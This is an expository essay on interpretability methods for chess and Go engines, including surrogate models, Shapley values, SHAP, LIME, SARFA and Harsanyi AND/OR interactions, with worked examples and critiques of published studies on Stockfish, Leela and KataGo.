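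Removing an overlapping feature makes the remaining weights more stable but also changes what they measure. In the invented example with a correlation of 0.58, dropping mobility raises the weight of material from 0.55 to 0.77. Similarly, when imbalance, which includes a bonus for two bishops, is removed, the bishop-pair feature can receive credit that the two features would otherwise have shared.

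### What the reported shares add up to

Thirteen concepts can enter a surrogate in more than six billion orders, so Pálsson and Björnsson estimated the Shapley values from a random sample of orders. They state that they measured contribution in $r^2$, which means that the shares divide the surrogate's fit over the whole set of positions. A share of 0.4 for material does not mean that material supplies 40% of the evaluation in any particular position. (Shapley values can divide the evaluation of a single position among its pieces, but that is a separate calculation.)

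| Concept | Hand-written: share | Network: share | Network: percentage of its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 55.0 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 25.0 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 7.3 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 5.3 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 3.1 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 2.5 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Rooks | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.4 |
| Bishops | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.3 |
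| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.3 |
| Pawns | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Knights | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Queens | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **1.000** | **0.749** | **100** |

Shapley shares of an $R^2$ have to add up to that $R^2$. The shares for the hand-written evaluation add up to 1.000, which agrees with its surrogate's $R^2$ of 0.999. The shares for the network add up to 0.749, but its surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.497, so these two figures cannot come from the same calculation. Neither the paper nor Pálsson's (2024) dissertation, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, which reprints the paper's results, explains the difference.

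Part of the uncertainty is how the researchers measured the fit when some concepts were missing. The paper cites Lipovetsky and Conklin's method, which fits a new surrogate for every set of concepts. But Pálsson describes the sampling procedure in general terms as starting from a baseline, such as all features at zero, and adding one feature at a time. That could be done with a single fitted surrogate, which would give different shares. In the example where the evaluation ignores mobility, refitting gives mobility a share of 0.245, while a single surrogate with a weight of zero for mobility gives it a share of zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a Shapley value reported without its function $v$ an "underdetermined quantity".

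The discrepancy affects the paper's conclusions. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that winnable and passed pawns matter more to the network than to the hand-written evaluation because their shares are 0.187 and 0.055 for the network, against 0.147 and 0.045 for the hand-written evaluation. If all the network's shares are scaled down by the same factor so that they add up to 0.497, these two fall to 0.124 and 0.036, below those of the hand-written evaluation.

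They also conclude that the network puts less weight on material than the hand-written evaluation does. Material's share is lower for the network, but mainly because the surrogate fits the network less well overall. Material accounts for 55% of the network's total and 57% of the hand-written evaluation's. The result for king safety is more robust, since its share is much lower for the network in all of these calculations.

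Differences of one or two thousandths at the bottom of the table may mean nothing. The paper gives no margins of error for the shares, although methods for calculating them exist, including one in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020).

### Does a larger share mean that the network relies more on a concept?

The hand-written evaluation can test this inference. Its terms all have equal weight, so one point for well-placed queens counts as much as one point of material. Yet material has a share of 0.573 and the queens term only 0.001, because some terms vary much more than others. According to Pálsson, material can reach thousands of points, and king safety and passed pawns can reach hundreds, while the other terms are typically smaller.

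The choice of positions therefore affects shares, just as it affected the scaled weights in the previous section, but shares depend on the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the evaluation is material plus one unrelated term with a standard deviation of one pawn. Material then gets 90% of the credit in the lopsided amateur games, where its standard deviation is three pawns, and 20% in the grandmaster openings, where it is half a pawn.

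Pálsson and Björnsson reduced this problem by using the same positions for both evaluations, so a difference between the two columns of shares cannot arise only because one function received more lopsided positions. But the differences were still measured on one dataset, and using only endgames might change their size or even their direction.

Shares also depend on which other concepts are in the list. If we add an identical copy of material to the surrogate in the first example, each copy gets a share of 0.233 and mobility's share drops from 0.30 to 0.233, although the evaluations and positions haven't changed. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) shows more generally that when one feature determines the predictable part of an outcome and the list contains $d$ perfectly correlated features, each receives only $1/d$ of the credit.

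The three equal shares would also be a poor guide for choosing which two features to keep in a shorter surrogate. The best pair is mobility and one copy of material, since the second copy adds nothing. *MinShap* (2026) points out that ranking features by their Shapley values cannot in general identify the best subset.

Stockfish's list contains no exact duplicates, but the ranking still depends on how people chose to divide the concepts. In the hand-written evaluation, each of the five piece-quality terms ranks below threats, but their shares add up to 0.018, compared with 0.012 for threats.

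Even a correctly calculated share applies only to the concept as Stockfish's programmers defined it. The threats term has a share of 0.004 for the network and 0.012 for the hand-written evaluation. The lower share may not mean that the network takes less account of threats, because Pálsson and Björnsson concluded from individual positions that the network was better at evaluating them.

They examined by hand positions in which the two evaluations clearly favoured opposite sides. The network seemed to do better with forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns that could soon promote. In one position, a White knight on e4 can move to f6, where it gives check and attacks a rook on d7. The network's evaluation favours White before the knight moves, but the hand-written one does not. In another, both sides have a pawn two moves from promotion. Black is to move and wins because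 the new queen will give check, and again only the network's evaluation reflects this. The hand-written function would need a search to find the same threats.

King safety shows a similar pattern. In two of the published positions, the hand-written evaluation gives the attacking side a large bonus for king safety, while the network slightly prefers the defender, which the researchers judge to be correct. They found that the hand-written function often overestimates the danger when a rook or queen can attack the king immediately. They attribute the low share to the network having found a different and better way to evaluate king safety. A network that ignores the king could also produce a low share, so this explanation could not be established from the shares alone.

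The researchers chose the individual positions by inspection and do not report how often the network was right when the two evaluations disagreed. The examples therefore show that the network can recognise some tactical threats without search, but not how reliably. McGrath and colleagues attributed similar abilities in AlphaZero to its network learning to propose moves and evaluate positions at the same time. However, Stockfish's network has no policy head, so learning to propose moves cannot be necessary for recognising such threats.

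## How much does each piece contribute in a single position?

A surrogate fitted to a whole dataset gives every rook the same value, even one stuck behind its own pawns. A local surrogate can avoid this because it is fitted only to one position and altered versions of it, usually with pieces removed.

It is again a weighted sum, but its features are now the pieces on the board:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_n z_n.$$

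Here $z_i$ is 1 if piece $i$ is on the altered board and 0 if it is missing. The number $\phi_i$ is the contribution of piece $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the output when all $n$ pieces are missing.

### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to explain single predictions of any classifier. LIME samples inputs close to the original, records the classifier's predictions for them, and fits a linear model with only a few features. Samples that resemble the original count for more. For a chess position $x$, LIME would choose the contributions that minimise

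$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[f(x_z) - g(z)\big]^2,$$

where $x_z$ is an altered board, $f(x_z)$ is the engine's evaluation of it, and the weight $\pi(z)$ shrinks as more pieces go missing. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this procedure adds uncertainty of its own to the coefficients.

A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses the same additive form but imposes three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. Once a researcher has decided how to evaluate incomplete inputs, only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. These are the averages over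 orders from the previous section, but here they divide one position's evaluation instead of a surrogate's $R^2$.

Suppose White has a rook and a pawn, Black has only a king, and the engine evaluates the four possible boards as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Pieces besides the kings | Engine | SHAP | LIME, equal weights | LIME, kings-only board ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.850 |
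| Rook | 0.90 | 0.725 | 0.813 | 0.900 |
| Pawn | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.713 | 0.800 |
| Rook and pawn | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0.938 | 0.850 |
| *Rook's contribution* | | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.05 |
| *Pawn's contribution* | | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.05 |

The rook adds 0.40 when it enters before the pawn and 0.05 when it enters after it, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.225. The pawn adds 0.30 when it enters first but lowers the evaluation by 0.05 when it enters second, so its SHAP value is 0.125. Adding both values to the starting 0.50 gives 0.85, the evaluation of the actual position.

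Yet removing the pawn from the board raises the evaluation from 0.85 to 0.90. A player would therefore be wrong to read its SHAP value of 0.125 as a sign that the pawn is helping in this position. The value is positive because it also counts what the pawn would add if the rook weren't there.

LIME can give either answer, depending on its weights. If all four boards count equally, its contributions match SHAP's in this example, although the surrogate predicts 0.938 for the actual position. With three or more pieces, the contributions generally would not match. If the weights exclude the kings-only board, the surrogate matches the other three boards exactly, and the contributions become the effects of removing each piece. The sign of the pawn's contribution therefore depends on how far from the actual position the surrogate is fitted.

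### Removing the pieces from a chessboard

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies the method to real engines, mainly Stockfish 17.1. Chess teachers have long told players to imagine a position without one of its pieces, and Spinnato's procedure removes pieces systematically.

It starts by converting centipawns into a number between 0 and 1 with the Lichess formula from the first section. Centipawn scores have no upper limit, and engines often represent a forced mate by an arbitrary huge number. Spinnato calls the result White's probability of winning, but a dead draw gets 0.5, so the number is closer to the expected score defined at the start.

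Both kings stay on the board because no engine can evaluate a position without them. Every altered board also keeps the original side to move and castling rights. When only the kings are left, the game is drawn, so $\phi_0$ is 0.5.

Removing a piece can create an illegal position in which a king is in check when it is the other player's turn. The procedure then gives the move to the other side. If the engine still rejects the position, the procedure assigns it a score of 0.5.

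Stockfish searched the original position for up to five seconds and each altered board for up to a tenth of a second. The contributions therefore explain the score after search, not the network's static evaluation. The longer search of the original position could also account for part of the difference between its score and those of the altered boards.

The number of boards doubles with each additional piece. Fourteen pieces besides the kings give 16,384 boards, which took around five minutes to evaluate on an Apple M1 Pro, and Spinnato puts the practical limit at about that many pieces. The starting position of a game has 30 such pieces and would give more than a billion boards. The procedure therefore evaluates at most 10,000 altered boards and estimates the contributions from that sample.

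In the smallest published example, White has rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a queen on c6, and Stockfish calls the position equal. The rooks contribute 0.28 each and the queen −0.56. Because Spinnato printed the engine's evaluations of all eight boards, it is possible to check the surrogate against them:

| Pieces besides the kings | Engine | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One rook | 0.98 | 0.78 |
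| Both rooks | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Queen | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Queen and one rook | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Queen and both rooks | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SHAP guarantees that the surrogate matches the agent's evaluation only on the kings-only board and the full board. The surrogate is off by 0.20 for a single rook, and two of its outputs are impossible as expected scores. One rook is enough to win, so the second adds almost nothing, but a weighted sum must add the same 0.28 for each rook on every board.

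### A trapped rook, a harmful pawn and two engines

Spinnato's best illustration of why context matters is an endgame in which each side has a rook and four pawns. White's rook on b2 contributes 0.56 in White's favour, while Black's rook on b5 contributes only 0.32 in Black's, although a table of fixed piece values would treat them as equal. Spinnato attributes the gap to mobility, because the surrounding pawns leave the black rook little room.

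The two rooks account for about half of White's advantage. White's four pawns contribute 0.52 in total and Black's four contribute 0.27, so the pawns account for the other half. Some of the pawns' contribution may be credit for restricting the black rook. SHAP averages over the orders in which pieces can be added, and any given pawn is added after the rook in half of them. The black rook's 0.32 therefore includes many boards where the rook is free, and doesn't measure what it is worth while trapped. Moving the rook to an open square and evaluating the position again would test the mobility explanation more directly.

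The value of a bishop or knight also changes with the position. In an open endgame where White's bishop outmanoeuvres Black's knight, the bishop contributes 0.36 for White and the knight 0.26 for Black. In another endgame, where pawns restrict the bishop, the bishop contributes 0.27 and the knight 0.40.

One of Spinnato's positions contains a more extreme case than the pawn in the invented example. White is losing, with an evaluation of 0.031, and White's pawn on f4 has a contribution of −0.16. The pawn stands between White's rook on f3 and Black's king on f7. Without it, Black would be in checkmate, so removing it from the actual position raises the evaluation from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Averaging over all the altered boards reduces this effect to 0.16.

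This result also depends on the repair rule. It is White's turn in the original position, so removing only the pawn leaves Black's king in check on White's move, which is illegal. The board counts as checkmate only because the procedure switches the turn to Black. Scoring every illegal board as a draw would have changed the pawn's contribution.

Spinnato also compared Stockfish with Leela on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both engines prefer White, Stockfish at 0.906 and Leela at 0.671:

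| Piece | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| White rook on f6 | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Black queen on h8 | −0.30 | −0.35 |

According to Spinnato, Stockfish rates the rook significantly higher than the queen, while Leela rates them about equally. But the differences between the engines are only 0.06 and 0.05. The position has 16 pieces besides the kings, which is above Spinnato's practical limit, so a sample of 10,000 would cover at most about 15% of the 65,536 possible boards. Spinnato gives no margin of error for this sampling in the comparison.

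The two engines' centipawns may not be equivalent either. In the first section's sample output, Leela's own probabilities gave an expected score of 0.557 at +33 centipawns, while the Lichess curve converts +33 to 0.530. Some of the disagreement in the table could therefore come from the conversion rather than from how the engines value the rook.

All of this evidence consists of positions that Spinnato chose to illustrate chess themes. Spinnato doesn't measure how closely the additive surrogate matches the engine on altered boards, and acknowledges that no controlled study has tested whether the explanations help learners. Mücke and Pfahler (2022) complain in *Check Mate* that researchers often evaluate explanation methods only by visual assessment or anecdotes. The examples make a good case that piece values should vary with the position, but they don't show how often the particular values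 are right.

### What stands in for a missing piece?

The theorem behind SHAP does not specify how to evaluate an incomplete input, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the contributions depend on that choice.

Deleting pieces is a natural choice in chess, but it produces strange positions. SHAP averages the effect of removing a piece over boards with different numbers of other pieces left, and it gives each number the same total weight. In a position with 14 pieces besides the kings, the effect of removing a piece while the other 13 stay in place gets only one fourteenth of the weight. Half of the weight falls on boards where at most six of the other 13 remain. Many of these boards have a balance of forces that hardly ever arises in play, such as a queen and two rooks against three pawns.

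A network's evaluation may be unreliable on a board unlike any in its training data, and any errors will carry over into the pieces' contributions. Spinnato's use of search provides some protection, since Stockfish can calculate many moves ahead even in a tenth of a second. The same method applied to AlphaZero's value head alone would not have that protection.

One way to avoid strange boards is to average the network's evaluations over real positions that contain the remaining pieces. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with such an average. But a piece can then receive credit for whatever usually accompanies it, just as mobility received credit in the previous section although the evaluation ignored it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with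 Shapley Values*, explain that drawing the missing values independently prevents this but brings back impossible combinations.

Another option is to replace whatever is missing with a special marker. Beechey and colleagues object that nothing leads an agent to interpret such a marker as "unknown" unless the marker appeared in its training. A chess network has learned to handle empty squares, but it treats them as empty rather than unknown. When the pawn on f4 is removed, the engine therefore treats the rook's path as clear.

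A video game may have no discrete piece to remove, so researchers blur or cover part of the screen instead. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares LIME with related methods, and testing any of them required first choosing how to alter the image.

The contributions also depend on the choice of baseline $\phi_0$, because they explain only the difference between the evaluation and the baseline. Spinnato's baseline is the evaluation of two bare kings, so in the invented example the contributions of the rook and pawn add up to $0.85 - 0.50 = 0.35$. If we instead use the board with only the rook as the baseline, the difference is −0.05, and all of it belongs to the pawn. The pawn's contribution changes from positive to negative, although the engine and the position are the same.

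Many applications of SHAP use the average prediction over a dataset as the baseline. Spinnato's charts also label the 0.5 baseline as an expected value, but it is the evaluation of a single board with only the two kings. This baseline requires no dataset, and every engine gives that board the same evaluation. But it is very different from a middlegame position, where a player more likely wants to know why the position is worse than it was a move ago.

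### Explaining a move instead of an evaluation

In one of Spinnato's puzzles, White can force checkmate in two moves, the evaluation is 0.999, and White's knight contributes 0.02. White's queen and rook would win without the knight, so it could hardly raise the evaluation even if the fastest mate depended on it. Its small contribution therefore doesn't justify Spinnato's suggestion that a solver can concentrate on the other pieces. Finding the right move requires a method that compares moves.

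Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, developed one called SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution). It removes one piece at a time and measures how much the removal hurts the engine's chosen move relative to the alternatives. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the engine's score for move $a$ in position $s$. SARFA converts the scores into shares,

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},$$

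where $\hat a$ is the chosen move and the sum includes only moves that are legal both before and after the removal. The drop in this share after the removal is $\Delta p$. SARFA also calculates shares among the other moves alone and measures how much the removal changes them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical. It then sets $K = 1/(1+D)$ and gives the piece a score of

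$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

A piece scores highly if removing it makes the chosen move much less attractive and leaves the ranking of the other moves alone. Suppose the engine prefers move A to moves B and C, with these invented scores in pawns:

| Board | A | B | C | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| White's queen removed | −7 | −8 | −9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
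| White's knight removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Black's pawn removed | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The queen scores zero because losing it hurts every move equally. The knight scores highly because move A depends on it. Attributing the evaluation instead would put the queen near the top, which was Puri and colleagues' main objection to two earlier methods.

Removing the pawn doesn't affect A and only makes B better, so ideally the pawn's score would be low. In this example the penalty reduces the score only slightly, to 0.55. The result also depends on the units. If the same evaluations were in centipawns, the exponentials would differ so much that the pawn and the knight would both score almost exactly 1.

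Puri and colleagues tested whether the resulting maps help people. They gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods, which highlighted the pieces that the method considered important:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
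| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than with no map, but they did worse with maps from either of the older methods than with no map. A plausible-looking explanation can therefore mislead people. Puri and colleagues observed that Greydanus and colleagues' maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

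The table has no margins of error. The study also measures how useful the maps are as hints, because each map highlights the pieces behind a strong engine's move. A player can use such a hint without learning why the engine chose it.

Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated the marked pieces from the others with an AUC of 0.92, meaning a marked piece outscored an unmarked one 92% of the time. The scores agree well with the experts' judgment, but the engine may rely on different pieces.

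Puri and colleagues acknowledge three limits of SARFA. It can't score an empty square, although an open file is often the reason for a move. Some altered boards are invalid, as in Spinnato's method. Because SARFA removes only one piece at a time, it can miss dependencies between pieces.

Removing one piece can show what a model's decision depends on even when the model's internal signals do not. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) tested an image model on chess puzzles in which the player can win an enemy piece. Removing that piece lowered the strength of the model's chosen move by 0.67, while removing another enemy piece lowered it by 0.05. The model's attention maps, which show how strongly it weights each part of its input, did not reveal this dependence.

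### Predicting a result and achieving it

Attributions of an evaluation can also miss the marks that force a move, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows with tic-tac-toe. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function returns 0 in every position it meets. Even when the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent has to block, the Shapley values of the value function are zero for all nine squares, including the two with those marks, because knowing what is on a square never changes the prediction.

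A feature can also get a nonzero contribution when the agent doesn't need it to choose a move. Suppose the best move in a small grid is always north, and squares have a value of 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row. If the agent is in the lower row, its vertical coordinate gets a contribution of −0.5, because knowing it lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. But an agent that couldn't see the coordinate would still go north and collect the same reward.

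Beechey and colleagues conclude that attributing a value function explains a predictor, not the agent's performance. To explain performance, they hide some features from the agent in one state, have it follow its average behaviour across all states that match what it can still see, and calculate how much the expected return changes. In the tic-tac-toe position, an agent that can't see the opponent's marks may fail to block and then lose, so those squares can now receive credit.

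This doesn't make attributions of an evaluation wrong. A player who asks why the engine shows 0.85 is asking about a prediction, and the 2025 paper by Beechey and colleagues treats predictions as a legitimate target alongside behaviour and outcomes. But Spinnato's contributions don't show which pieces Stockfish must take into account to play well. Performance attributions are limited too. *BXRL* (2026) notes that they can assign zero to a feature that is central to the game if seeing it doesn't improve the agent's decisions. When a chess player has only one legal move, for example, every piece would get zero.

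Explaining performance also takes a lot of computation, because each combination of hidden features requires a new estimate of the expected return. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to do most of this computation. One network predicts the agent's behaviour when some features are hidden, another estimates the resulting return, and a third outputs the contributions of all the features at once. These networks can be reused across states, whereas Spinnato's procedure has to start again for every position.

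Beechey and Şimşek checked the approximation on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact Shapley values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each network. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be too large to settle the 0.06 difference between Stockfish and Leela if it applied on the same scale. Errors also accumulated, since a network trained on another network's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

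The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training for the explanations of behaviour remained stable and took about as many updates as in the other large versions, but the exact values could not be computed. A low training loss there shows only that the contributions match targets supplied by a second network, and both could be wrong. In one sample position, the explanation did at least give no credit to the empty rows for unused guesses, as a correct one would. Beechey and Şimşek did not test the explanations on users, but they say such studies are essential.

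## What happens when pieces matter only in combination?

Some pieces contribute nothing until another piece joins them. This is common in Go, where players place stones to surround territory. Two white stones may together close off a corner that neither could close off alone. Suppose a network scores this position 1 for White, and 0 if either or both stones are missing. Each stone's Shapley value is 0.5, so an additive surrogate using these values predicts 0.5 when one stone is removed, but the network's score is 0. No other contributions would fit every board, because matching the one-stone boards requires a contribution of 0 from each stone, and the surrogate would then predict 0 instead of 1 for both stones together.

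The solution is to give the combination a term of its own. The Harsanyi interaction, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963 for games between cooperating players, measures what a set of pieces $S$ adds beyond all the smaller sets inside it:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

Here $v(T)$ is the evaluation when only the pieces in $T$ remain, and the signs alternate with the number of missing pieces. Each stone alone has an interaction of $0 - 0 = 0$. The pair has an interaction of $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, and a surrogate with only this term matches the evaluations of all four boards.

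The same formula shows what the additive surrogate missed in Spinnato's endgame with two white rooks and a black queen:

| Pieces in the set | Interaction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| One rook | 0.48 |
| Both rooks | −0.46 |
| Queen | −0.48 |
| Queen and one rook | −0.22 |
| Queen and both rooks | 0.42 |

We can recover the engine's evaluation of any board by adding the interactions of every set whose pieces are all present. With both rooks and no queen, the sum is $0.50 + 0.48 + 0.48 - 0.46 = 1.00$, compared with 1.06 from the additive surrogate.

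*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) proves that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the variables involved. A rook therefore receives $0.48 - 0.46/2 - 0.22/2 + 0.42/3 = 0.28$, the contribution that Spinnato reported. This 0.28 combines a large gain from having a rook with a large deduction for the benefit that the other rook already provides.

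### AND and OR interactions

Harsanyi interactions are AND relationships, since each takes effect only when all its pieces are present. They are clumsy for describing pieces that can replace each other. An OR interaction takes effect when at least one of its pieces is present and disappears only when all of them are gone. Without the queen, two different sets of interactions reproduce the engine's evaluations of the rooks:

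| | AND only | AND and OR |
|---|---|---|
| Each rook alone | 0.48 | 0 |
| Both rooks | −0.46 | 0.02 |
| At least one rook | not used | 0.48 |
| Total size, ignoring signs | 1.42 | 0.50 |

The second description is shorter and easier to read: having a rook adds 0.48, and having both adds another 0.02. But we can't tell from the evaluations alone which description is right, because both match them exactly. To choose the second, we have to prefer explanations with fewer and smaller terms.

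Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, used this preference to build a surrogate of KataGo's value network. Their target was the log-odds of a win for White,

$$v = \ln\frac{p_{\text{white}}}{1-p_{\text{white}}},$$

which is 0 for a 50% chance, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. Unlike a probability, this number has no upper or lower limit. The Lichess formula from the first section makes centipawns proportional to log-odds, so the scale resembles the one that chess engines use.

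The researchers let KataGo play against itself to produce a position, then selected five white and five black stones and kept the rest of the board fixed. Keeping or removing each of the ten stones gives 1,024 boards, while doing the same with all the stones after 40 moves would give about a trillion. Removing stones never makes a Go board illegal, but it can produce boards unlike those KataGo trained on, as in the previous section.

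For each altered board, the method splits the score into two parts:

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) + p_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) - p_T.$$

It calculates AND interactions from the first part with Harsanyi's formula, and OR interactions from the second with

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v_{\text{or}}(N\setminus T),$$

where $N$ is the full set of ten stones. The numbers $p_T$ are free, and the method chooses them to make the total size of all the interactions as small as possible:

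$$\min_{p}\; \sum_S |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|.$$

The method also lets each board's score shift by up to 0.38 to absorb small irregularities in the network's output, which would otherwise grow in the alternating sums. If the errors on different boards are independent and equally large, an interaction between two stones has twice the standard error of a single evaluation, and an interaction between ten stones has 32 times the standard error. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples* (2025) gives the same reason for removing noise. But a shift of 0.38 is not trivial, since it would move an even position from 50% to 59%.

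### When counting stones looks like a shape

In this first version, 80–85% of the interactions had negligible effects. Zhou and colleagues had reason to expect something similar, because *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) proves that a network has few sizeable interactions under certain conditions. One condition is that the network's output falls as more of the input is removed. This fits an image classifier better than a Go network, because removing black stones usually raises White's score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check whether KataGo meets the conditions, so they measured the interactions directly.

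Most of the remaining interactions involved many stones. This was a problem because the project aimed to teach people shapes they could recognise in other games, and a pattern of eight stones is unlikely to appear again.

The researchers traced many of these large interactions to the number of stones on the board. White and Black have nearly equal numbers in real games, so KataGo was trained on few boards where one side has four or five more stones. On such boards, its average score levels off instead of rising steadily with each extra stone.

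A score that levels off as stones are added can create large interactions even when the arrangement of the stones doesn't matter. Suppose White's score rises by 1 for each of the first two white stones and then stops rising. Every set of three white stones then has an AND interaction of −1, every set of four has +2, and a set of five has −3. Five white stones therefore produce 16 interactions of three or more stones, none of which corresponds to a shape on the board.

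Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting a separate constant for each difference between the numbers of white and black stones, from −5 to 5. They started each constant at the average score for boards with that difference, then adjusted it along with the other free numbers to shrink the interactions. In the invented example, subtracting the averages would remove all 16 interactions.

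The correction made interactions involving many stones much weaker in KataGo too. Across 50 positions, more than 90% of interactions now had small effects. The researchers also describe an optional penalty that counts interactions among six to ten stones more heavily. With that penalty, a surrogate's simple shapes would partly reflect the researchers' preference for them.

The correction also changes what the surrogate explains. The original position has five white and five black selected stones, and the background board has none of either, so the difference in numbers is zero for both. Subtracting the same constant from both leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the correction can only change how that gap is divided among the stones and their combinations. A white stone's credit now depends on whether a board is better or worse for White than the constant for that board's difference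 in numbers, so the stone no longer gets credit simply for being an extra stone.

### What professional players made of the shapes

Even after the correction, each position had about 100 to 250 sizeable interactions, which the researchers considered too many to teach. They therefore looked for smaller groups of stones, which they call coalitions, that appear inside several interactions. The attribution of a coalition $T$, using the formula from Zheng and colleagues, is

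$$\varphi(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\,\big[I_{\text{and}}(S)+I_{\text{or}}(S)\big].$$

An interaction counts only if it includes every stone in the coalition. For example, the coalition of stones 1, 3 and 8 receives three quarters of an interaction among stones 1, 3, 8 and 9. A positive total favours White.

Professional Go players guided the choice of 50 coalitions. The main text shows 16 of them, from four games, and an appendix adds examples from four more games. A footnote identifies the players as co-authors of the paper, but the study doesn't report how many took part. The players interpreted the attributions after seeing them, and the study doesn't report how often they agreed with KataGo. It also didn't test whether anyone learned to play better.

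The players found that the attributions made sense in several cases. In one game, adding white stone 1 to a coalition lowered the coalition's attribution. The researchers took this to mean that the stone was a low-value move, and the players agreed. In another, the coalition of stones 1, 5 and 8 had a higher attribution than the coalition of stones 1, 2 and 8. The players thought stone 5 was worth more than stone 2 because it protected four other white stones.

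The attributions don't support the comparison, although the players' opinions of these moves may well be right. Suppose stones A and B add 1 to White's score only when both are present, while stone C always adds 2. The coalition of A and B has an attribution of 1, but the coalition of A, B and C has an attribution of 0 because no interaction includes all three stones. By the researchers' reasoning, C would look like a wasted move, although it is the most valuable of the three. The change in KataGo's score when C is removed would measure C's value directly.

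Other results puzzled the players:

| Game | Stones in the coalition | Attribution | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | White |
| 3 | 3, 6, 7 | −1.15 | Black |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.34 | White |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 9 | −1.71 | Black |

In both games, replacing one stone changes which side the coalition favours, and the players couldn't explain why. In a game from the appendix, the attributions suggested that a black stone was a low-value move, but the players considered it valuable.

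Zhou and colleagues regard such conflicts as possible new insights into Go. KataGo is stronger than any human player, so it may use patterns that players have no name for. But a coalition's sign can also depend on how the method splits the score between AND and OR interactions. In the rook example, the pair has an attribution of −0.46 with AND interactions alone and +0.50 with the shorter description, although the engine's evaluations and the individual rooks' Shapley values are the same in both cases. Before treating a puzzling sign as knowledge about Go, one would want to check that it stays the same under a different split and that KataGo still prefers the same side when it plays the position out.

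### How much of KataGo does the surrogate capture?

The complete set of interactions always reproduces the score of every altered board. With AND interactions alone, the formula converts 1,024 evaluations into 1,024 interactions. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that Harsanyi's formula is the only one that achieves this match with AND terms. The proof holds for any function, so the match would be just as exact if the scores were random.

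Later papers nevertheless rely heavily on the match. *Technical Report* (2025) describes the interactions as a "surrogate logical model" that captures the network's complete inference logic. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that interactions can "roughly" count as the patterns a network uses. In their own paper, Zheng and colleagues report errors of less than one millionth when they rebuild Shapley values from coalition attributions. This confirms the arithmetic, but it can't show that a network reasons in coalitions.

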